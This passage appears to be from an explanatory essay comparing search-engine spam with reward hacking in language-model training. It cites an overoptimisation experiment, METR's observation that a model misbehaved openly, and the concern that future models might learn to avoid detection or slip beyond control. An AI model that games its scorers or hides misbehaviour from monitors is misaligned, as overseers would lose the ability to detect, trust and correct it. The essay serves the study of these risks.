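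In both search and AI training, a hidden or learned scorer is under strong pressure. But spammers are outsiders with their own aims, which Google can't change. The camera shop's owner, for example, wanted customers before Google existed. A language model gets its tendencies from training, so its developers have more control over them but may also create the problem themselves. The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment happened without an adversary. Most search spam is adversarial, so it is poor evidence about that kind of failure and more relevant to models that deliberately work around a test.

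Search companies have also been able to repair their rankings after each failure. AI developers can do this to some extent by collecting new human judgments and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should reduce the damage, though they didn't test it. But repair is possible only if people notice the failure and it is small enough to survive, as a bad page of search results usually is. Alignment researchers worry about AI systems that people could lose control of, and search has no example of that.

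Gaming may also become harder to notice. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught it. METR says it could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Google's claim about spam-free visits has the same weakness, because it may not count spam that Google failed to detect.
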